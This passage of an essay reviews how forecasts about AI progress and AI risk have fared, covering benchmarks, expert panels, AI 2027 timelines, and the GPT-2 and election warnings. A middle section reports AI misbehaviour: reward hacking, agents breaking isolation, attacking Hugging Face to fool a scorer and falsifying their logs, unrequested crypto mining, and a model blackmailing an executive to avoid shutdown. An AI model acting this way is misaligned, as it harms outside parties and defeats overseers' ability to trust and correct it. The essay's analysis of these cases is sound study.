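| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
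| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The software benchmark was the only one on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies were competing hard on this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI found those arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that the score didn't go higher.

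The biggest surprise was revenue, which the respondents underestimated even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. But even someone who knew the right figure and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. So a good record over one year doesn't help much in choosing between timeline forecasts.

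### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run regularly since June 2025. The institute questions a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Several of the expert panel's forecasts for 2026 already look too slow.

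In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But a reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

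In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long skilled people take to do the work. The best system was then at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Most of the increase that the experts had expected to take eight months had happened in under three weeks.

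The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably drawn level on that benchmark by July 2026. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). AI hasn't clearly passed the best people yet, but even the 2028 forecast may prove too late.

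The panel's most famous forecast concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports shorter-range forecasts of 10 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-readable mathematics and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with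 several proof-checking programs.

This is only modest evidence that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Before the survey, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, they had about a 9 percent chance of solving at least one more by the end of 2027 and a 19 percent chance by the end of 2030. The panel's answers were 10 and 20 percent, almost exactly what the base rate gives with no allowance for AI improving. The match may be a coincidence, but many of the more doubtful experts cited the slow record. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so some of their doubt was about whether a solution could meet that requirement in time.

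Those who gave higher odds tended to cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a competitor solved it about two months after his deadline. Hassabis was much closer to the truth than the median expert, though an outsider would have been right to suspect a company boss of exaggerating.

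### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had come due and four of those had failed. The one success was the prediction that AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025.

The oldest failure is a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That is a much narrower claim, since radiologists also decide which scans to take, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures.

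Two of the other failures are predictions for 2025. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce. In the fourth, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his prediction seems to have come true there, but late.

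Self-driving cars have been behind forecasts for longer. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, Arizona. At the end of 2024 self-driving cars provided only about 0.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the panel now expects 20 percent by 2030.

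The ledger is a selection of the most publicized predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Executives who raise money on the promise of AI also have reasons to predict early dates. Their record is a good reason to move a chief executive's predicted date later, but not the panel's.

### The record of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent timeline forecast. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The title makes the group sound more certain than it was. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the story's sudden speed-up was 2028 at the time, and 2027 was only his single most likely year. His co-authors expected it later still. One of them, Scott Alexander, called the story roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral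 Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the measurable parts of the AI 2027 scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. The scenario had the best score on a software benchmark reaching 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The scenario also put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion, but the actual figure was slightly higher, at about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, and their result depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging them individually instead of by category would have given 75 percent in the first report.

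The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical trend but didn't include the big jumps some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, though he had thought a much faster pace was plausible. The group also found errors in its own model. Eli Lifland's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November.

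Forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026. In about three months, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast much faster progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

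Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the true figure is near the low end, the new evidence is much less dramatic.

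This group publicly revises its forecasts when the evidence changes, as experts should. But Lifland's date moved four years later in seven months and then several years earlier within the next twelve, so anyone using these forecasts should allow for more uncertainty than the latest one includes. Concluding from 2025 that the group's forecasts are always too early would also have been a mistake, because by its own account its model was too slow in 2026.

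### Why tests and effects diverge

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI does very well, and open-ended tasks, where it does much worse.

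The gap between test scores and effects could arise because organisations are slow to adopt AI or because AI is weak at open-ended work. If organisations are slow, AI already has the ability and the effects will come later. If AI is weak at open-ended work, the tests never measured the ability that employers need. Self-driving cars were late mainly for the second reason, because for years they couldn't cope with unusual situations on the road. Both explanations seem to apply to radiology. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals have to fit it into a job that involves much more than that.

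The successes of 2026 are mostly where Kapoor and colleagues would expect them, since a computer can check a proof or run a program. The three companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which fits less well with slow adoption. But $30 billion is only about a thousandth of US GDP, so most workplaces may have changed very little.

Differences in who made the forecasts probably also exaggerate the contrast. The forecasts that were too low for benchmark scores come mainly from surveys and tournaments, while the most embarrassingly early dates come from famous individuals, and people remember them because they failed. The pattern is weaker in the two exercises where the same people forecast both benchmark scores and AI's effects. Prieto found no clear bias in the economic forecasts, and Epoch AI's respondents overestimated public concern about technology but underestimated revenue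 by half. Forecasters have fairly clearly underestimated benchmark scores, but the evidence that they overestimate economic effects is much weaker.

AI research may not have to wait for slow institutions, because AI companies can use their own systems in it as soon as the systems work, without a regulator's permission or a hospital's budget. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks it probably does, and soon. Much of their disagreement about dates comes from this difference.

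### Current timeline forecasts

The most recent forecasts are decades apart, partly because they describe different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI research speeds up until AI beats every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |
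| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2047, if this century |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2050, if this century |

Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, gave his figures in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) rounds up people who changed their forecasts after the METR report. He reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also that many people remain sceptical.

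The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if the milestone comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the overall chance doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s.

The definition was also strict. The AI had to be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human worker, and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel also had to agree that it existed. Someone could expect AI to match the best researchers in 2028 and still give a much later date for meeting all these conditions.

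These conditions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and its shorter-range forecasts have mostly been too slow. The AI Futures Project answered within days of seeing its most alarming evidence yet, and its forecasts have reversed direction before. The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

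## How have warnings about AI itself turned out so far?

At the 2024 DealBook Summit, the columnist Kevin Roose, who chaired the panel on AI, said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. The usual reply is that hardly anyone had predicted those systems would end the world.

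Roose may be right about how listeners react, even if the reply is correct. Whether the advocates deserve that reaction depends on what they predicted. Some people predicted a catastrophe by a certain date, some warned of harm from a particular model, and some predicted how future AI systems would behave. Critics often treat these as the same. For example, they accuse advocates of predicting the end of the world and cite GPT-2 as evidence, but its makers were worried about spam and fake news.

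### Catastrophes with a date

The best-known warnings of 2023 set no date for a disaster, including the letter asking for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading AI researchers signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *Time* that everyone would probably die if someone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions. Nobody had built one, so the lack of a disaster after GPT-4's release doesn't refute him.

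A few people have given dates, though.

| Who and when | Prediction | Latest date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives and by default kills everyone | 2010 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | Risk of serious danger from AI within five years, ten at most | 2024 | Wrong on most readings |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | A bet that AI will wipe out humanity | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, 2024 | Humanity has more like 5 years left than 50, perhaps 2 or 10 | About 2034 | Not yet due |

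Musk's prediction comes from a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. His phrase "seriously dangerous" could mean almost anything, so a generous grader might call the prediction vague instead of wrong. Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction clearly failed, but it was about nanotechnology, not AI. Garfinkel (2022) explains in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky, then about twenty, wanted superintelligent AI to arrive quickly because he saw it as the way to survive nanotechnology.

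The reply to Roose therefore mostly holds. Even Geoffrey Hinton, whom critics accuse of raising false alarms, said in 2023 that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. But forecasters who set distant dates, or none, deserve no credit for not having been proven wrong.

Advocates have also proposed rules that made existing models sound more dangerous than they were. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, wanted strict requirements for models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, because it thought such models could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned (pursuing aims their makers didn't intend). Companies had already released models above that threshold, including Meta's Llama 2. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, but a reader who was alarmed by it and then saw no disaster had some reason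 to feel misled.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or so of coherent English. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse or spam. It called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The full model usually took a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

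The press made this more dramatic. The Gradient's *OpenAI* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's release strategy and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the next nine months while it looked for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but that there was no sign of anyone doing it. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention prompted the discussions, so the warning itself may have created some of the interest in misuse. They concluded that threats from less skilled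 people were "not as immediate as we previously thought", but acknowledged that they could not see what governments were doing.

The fears about what GPT-2 could do were reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. But there was still no strong evidence of misuse when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

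Withholding GPT-2 can't explain why so little happened after its release, since anyone could then download it. The warning was modest and heavily hedged, and it was a false alarm about GPT-2, but for language models in general the danger seems to have come later. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once someone offered an easy public interface for producing text, but said they couldn't predict when. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the stories read well enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them.

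People disagreed at the time about whether a warning this early was worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, approved of the caution but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field needed practice before it had to handle something more dangerous. That is a good reason to release a model in stages, but OpenAI could have done it with less publicity.

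### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Warnings about elections were much less hedged. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes one prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free speech researcher, reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote.

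In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call from a fake Joe Biden voice telling them not to vote in the primary. A street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest false stories of that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI.

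The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in 19, as Government Technology reports. It saw no clear sign that results had shifted from what polls predicted. Polls are often wrong by a few points, so this rules out large effects but not small ones.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his own voice. They estimated that making each deceptive fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The database surely missed some cases, but in a separate count of false claims about the American election, fakes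 made by ordinary editing outnumbered AI fakes seven to one.

Simon and Altay say cheap fakes change so little because political persuasion rarely works, whoever produces it. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on voters' choices in American general elections. In another experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

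These sceptics deserve credit for saying before the 2024 elections that the fears were overblown. Many of the people they contradicted were politicians and journalists, but 86 percent of AI researchers in a large survey were also significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. Someone can know what a model can write without knowing how voters will respond to it.

People renewed the warnings in 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled the predictions that 2024 would be the "first AI election" and warned about the American midterms. This time there was far more AI material. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, found that most of the AI-generated political adverts came from Republicans and showed Democrats in invented scenes. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated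 political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts didn't sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas, though he might have won by more without them. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, say that fundamental questions remain about how effective AI is in elections.

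### Gaming, deceiving and acquiring

People worried about AI have done better at predicting how AI systems would behave. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless designers counteracted it, an AI with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because both would help it achieve that goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while people were testing it, then turn on them once it was strong enough to win. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.

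Reward hacking is now common. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case it copied an answer that the scoring program had already calculated. There is less evidence of AI systems seeking resources. At the end of 2025 a team from Alibaba reported that a coding agent had started mining cryptocurrency on its training computers without being asked to.

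The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

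METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on some of the activity, and had so much material that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

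The break-in matches the prediction about reward hacking almost exactly, though on a much larger scale than a robot shutting its eyes. It fits the prediction about deception less neatly, because the agents were trying to fool a program rather than a person, and OpenAI had never set up the check that most concerned them. They acquired information and access for the task at hand, which is how Omohundro thought resource-seeking would start, but they weren't storing up power for later.

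Even people who expected misbehaviour didn't foresee this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had studied the risk of an AI takeover for years. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she was very wrong about at first. She had assumed the agents were stealing answers, and she hadn't expected some of them to risk failing their own tasks to help the others.

### Could these predictions have failed?

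Amodei and colleagues' prediction about reward hacking would have been wrong if AI agents had learned to do a day's skilled work without ever exploiting a badly designed test. But they gave no date or frequency, so no one could have declared the prediction false in any particular year. It was also a fairly safe prediction, because in 2016 OpenAI had already watched a program in a boat-racing game drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

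Bostrom's prediction that a dangerous AI will behave well until it is strong is much harder to test, because good behaviour today fits it and people tend to count bad behaviour in its favour too. The agents in July were clumsy and left a huge trail of evidence, which a patient deceiver would not do, so a sceptic can reasonably count their behaviour against the strongest form of the theory. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer.

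One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of the incident, since the agents may have just been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That may well be true, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on malice.

A larger problem is that many people who expect AI to game its tests don't expect it to kill anyone. Suppose that in 2016 a pessimist thought AI would cheat and that this would end in catastrophe, an engineer thought it would cheat and that people would fix it, and an optimist thought it would rarely cheat. Suppose also that the pessimist and the engineer both gave a 90 percent chance to the kind of behaviour we have seen, and the optimist gave it 30 percent. A reader who had thought all three equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist a 43 percent chance of being right, the engineer 43 percent and the optimist 14 percent. The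 behaviour is evidence for the pessimist over the optimist, but it doesn't help the reader choose between the pessimist and the engineer, who disagree about catastrophe.

Cotra has made a prediction that bears more directly on catastrophe. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could plausibly grow into a takeover. Her prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong by about March 2027, although it would be hard to score if an operation were well hidden.

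### Yudkowsky's record and his critics'

Garfinkel mainly criticizes Yudkowsky for making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself without much computing power. Progress has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side suggested. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel saw little reason to defer to him on that.

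Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked" and says a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also mentions a misjudgment by Hanson, who had praised Cyc, a project to teach a computer common sense by writing down facts one at a time. Cyc now looks like a dead end.

In the comments Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. That is sensible advice for choosing what to study but, as another commenter pointed out, less useful for deciding how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing other extinctions is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be without that risk, whereas at 50 percent it is worth half.

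Yudkowsky has had successes too. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 percent. AI did win gold, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour because he had given it at least twice the probability. Luck played a part, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025).

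Yudkowsky has since accused more moderate forecasters of expecting AI too late and worrying too little about it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he complains that in 2020 Open Philanthropy expected human-level AI in about 30 years and put the risk of ruin below 10 percent. A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that the dates in its main report were too late, but still thought 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the risk because "we haven't gotten much empirical evidence on the matter". He is right that expecting AI sooner doesn't make Yudkowsky right about its consequences.

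In a 2015 Vox article, Dylan Matthews worried that AI was distracting charitable people from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He means he was wrong to dismiss the idea that AI might soon matter enormously. He does not claim that he should have accepted anyone's estimate of the danger. Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he has an interest in the subject. Some of the people he credits also helped make their own predictions come true, including Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic.

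Other sceptics gave assurances that now look wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that AI had no survival instinct because it had never needed to evolve. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the AI down. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive 96 percent of the time. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test shows that a system can act to preserve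 itself without having evolved, but not that it would want to dominate anyone, which was the fear LeCun and Zador were answering.

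## Do past failures count as evidence about AI?

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. But one driver can be a 22-year-old, a nurse, a resident of Leeds and the owner of a sports car, and each of those groups has a different crash rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but can't solve it for an individual case.

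Whether superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe is an individual case, and AI fits into several classes with very different records.

| Class AI might belong to | What usually happened | Why AI might not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies people feared | Often some real harm, never extinction | None of them could make plans |
| Prophecies of the end of the world | The world carried on | Many relied on scripture or visions, not experiments |
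| General-purpose inventions, such as steam power | Enormous changes, many of them welcome | People decided what to do with them |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | Other species lost land, and some died out | People design AI and can test it |

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used classes like these to produce starting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimate rises with the weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, such as the large species that died out soon after people arrived.

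Even within one class, the same history can give different answers depending on how the cases are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, which divides one half by one more than the number of past cases. Sorting threatening inventions into about seven broad categories gives roughly 6 percent, while counting about eighty of them separately gives 0.6 percent.

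### Events and claims

Someone wondering whether it will rain tomorrow can look up how often it rains at this time of year. That record is a class of events, and it helps to set the prior. They can also look up how often the local forecaster is right, which is a class of claims and helps to set the likelihood ratio of the next forecast.

In the case of AI, the events are what past technologies did, and the claims are what people said about them beforehand. The argument that "technology has always turned out fine" is about the events, while "people always panic" is about the claims. A list of failed prophecies supports only the argument about panic, because it leaves out the harm that nobody predicted.

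Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long winning streak in public bets, used the record of past technology claims to forecast AI progress in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95 percent of the time. He bet $500 that by January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that "Base rates have clearly failed me", but still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning.

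A rule that is right 95 percent of the time should fail once in twenty, so this failure doesn't refute the rule. But the failure does illustrate Luu's complaint that Caplan's way of betting misses the big changes.

Other bets are about classes of events. Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky accepts that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history. The bet makes sense for him only if he thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than about one in six, so he must think the historical frequency is a poor guide to the next twenty years.

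Even choosing which events to count takes judgment. In August 2026, five people bet on whether American output per person would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the doubters, including the economist Benjamin Moll, put up $240,000 against $60,000 from a group including the philosopher William MacAskill. In official records, which begin in 1929, American output per person has grown that fast only in the early 1940s, when the country was arming for war, so anyone who leaves out those years will find no precedent.

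### Would people be warning anyway?

A sceptic can argue that we would hear much the same warnings even if AI were harmless, because of how people react to anything new and powerful.

People tend to be wary of novelty. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes this to status quo bias, which makes people overvalue what they already have, and to a dislike of uncertainty. Researchers who predict a catastrophe are also more likely to get a hearing from journalists, donors and politicians than those who predict gradual improvements in software. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that in the AI safety community, giving a high estimate of the chance of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment.

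People are also more likely to work on AI safety if they already find the arguments for AI catastrophe convincing. Suppose 1,000 students read those arguments, 50 are convinced, and 40 of those 50 go to work on AI safety. A survey of the field would find almost complete agreement, but only because the 950 unconvinced students went elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar bias among AI researchers in general, who often chose the subject because they thought it could change the world, and among forecasters, many of whom already worried about AI. Few people changed their minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, although participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

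AI warnings follow an old pattern in which a new power is coming, time is short, a few people understand what is happening, and the result will be either ruin or a kind of paradise. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by default before he expected AI to do so. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the expectation of doom came before the reasons for it.

This is the best version of the argument from failed prophecies because it doesn't require AI to resemble coffee, pesticides or bombs. If it is right, a listener should ignore warnings about AI, just as he should ignore the lightning-rod salesman's, however unusual the technology is.

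The warnings are probably not quite as uninformative as his, though. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, a large minority saw a substantial risk that machines would take over human affairs, decades before there was an AI safety community to recruit them or reward them for saying so. Status quo bias can also distort reassurance by leading people to assume that life will go on as usual.

The argument also applies only to claims we accept on someone's word. METR's records of AI agents attacking Hugging Face would be just as informative if every investigator were a lifelong pessimist, as long as the investigators reported them accurately.

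### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Any new case differs from the old ones in many ways, but the differences that matter are differences in the factors that affected how the earlier warnings turned out.

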